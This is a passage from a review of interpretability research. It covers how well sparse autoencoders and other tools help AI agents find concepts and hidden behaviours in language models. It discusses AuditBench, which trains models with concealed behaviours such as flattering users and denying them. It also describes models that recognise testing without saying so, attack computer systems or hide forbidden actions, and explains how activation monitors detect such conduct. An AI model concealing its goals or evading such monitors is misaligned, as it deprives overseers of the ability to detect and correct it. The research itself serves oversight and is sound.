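| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

Kimi K3 had the highest average and GPT-5.6 Luna the lowest. The best agents came close to the expert at separating texts, but their features steered only about half as well as the expert's. This gap is less surprising given that the tool reported only activations, which are a poor guide to steering, and that at least some of the expert features came from Neuronpedia's public steering presets.

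Comparing every feature with one expert choice can also undervalue a good alternative. GPT-5.6 Sol found a Portuguese feature that separated the texts perfectly and scored 88.8 in steering, above the expert's 85.0. The feature's rank score was only 4.0, because its average position was about 49 times as far down the list as the expert's.

The agents made some mistakes that a careful researcher would avoid. When looking for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 submitted one that had been more active on its English test sentence (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8). But when the same agent looked for a cat feature, it tested a promising candidate on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", saw that it responded to the letters "cat", and chose a better one.

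The benchmark tests only part of discovery, because the agents always searched for a concept specified in advance. Tan and colleagues leave open-ended searches to future work.

### Audits of models

An audit for hidden behaviour comes closer to real discovery. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

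For the SAE tool, the researchers ran 50 general questions through the model and collected the 50 most active features on each token. They discarded tokens whose features had no common theme and gave the rest to the agent.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another language model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The SAE result is important evidence against the discovery argument, because nobody had told the agent which concept to look for.

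The result applies to one way of using an SAE, though. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could surface good evidence without helping the agent, which sometimes neglected a tool, couldn't separate useful output from noise, or failed to form a guess from the evidence. A more capable investigator might do better with the same features. The training method also mattered. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but helped much less when the models learned from example conversations.

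Developers have used interpretability in audits of their own commercial models. Anthropic's researchers used SAE features, among other tools, to study evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes this work as influential in rethinking how to do interpretability.

In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a method from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers corroborated these findings with independent methods. In a separate test on a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than the baselines. The method is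 trained without concept labels, so it now competes directly with SAEs at discovery.

### Where practice stands

Google DeepMind's team has moved further from the original aim since its negative results on SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Smith and other team members describe a change from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving problems on which they can measure progress.

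In December 2026, Lindsey gave several reasons why the Anthropic team's priorities had changed over the previous year. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and safety work increasingly needs help from interpretability. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more. The team therefore wants to monitor activations directly. Tools that translate activations into words already support some of Anthropic's monitors, although they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

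Such monitoring often has a named target, like an attempt to deceive, so tests on known concepts are relevant. The team also investigates why models have misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems or trying to hide forbidden actions. The cause is unknown at the start of such an investigation, so the team needs methods that can discover it.

Concepts can also be discovered without a dictionary. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved "lens" that reads concepts out of a model's middle layers with a single matrix per layer. In their preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. They did not compare it with SAEs.

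### What a fair test of discovery needs

A fair test would hide the concept from everyone who chooses or tunes the tools, as well as from the investigator. AuditBench mostly meets this standard, but its researchers developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, covering six of the 14 behaviours. A cleaner test would have one team plant the behaviours and another build the tools.

The test would also need to compare the SAE with strong alternatives, including ordinary chat and a tool that describes activations in words. A frozen dictionary with its own automatic descriptions would be a useful control. If investigators did just as well with it, their success with the SAE would not be evidence that its learned features had helped.

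Every method should have the same budget. AuditBench stopped the agent after it had written 25,000 tokens, but this limit excluded text produced by the tools. The most successful tools used a second language model to write prompts, and the limit did not count that computation. A full budget would include it, along with any time people spend reading the results and a share of the computation used to train the SAE. That share shrinks as more investigations reuse the SAE.

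Scoring should also penalize wrong answers. If each guess had an independent 5% chance of being right, ten guesses would include a correct one 40% of the time. Requiring a single answer and including some models with no planted behaviour would show how often a tool leads its user to report a behaviour that isn't there.
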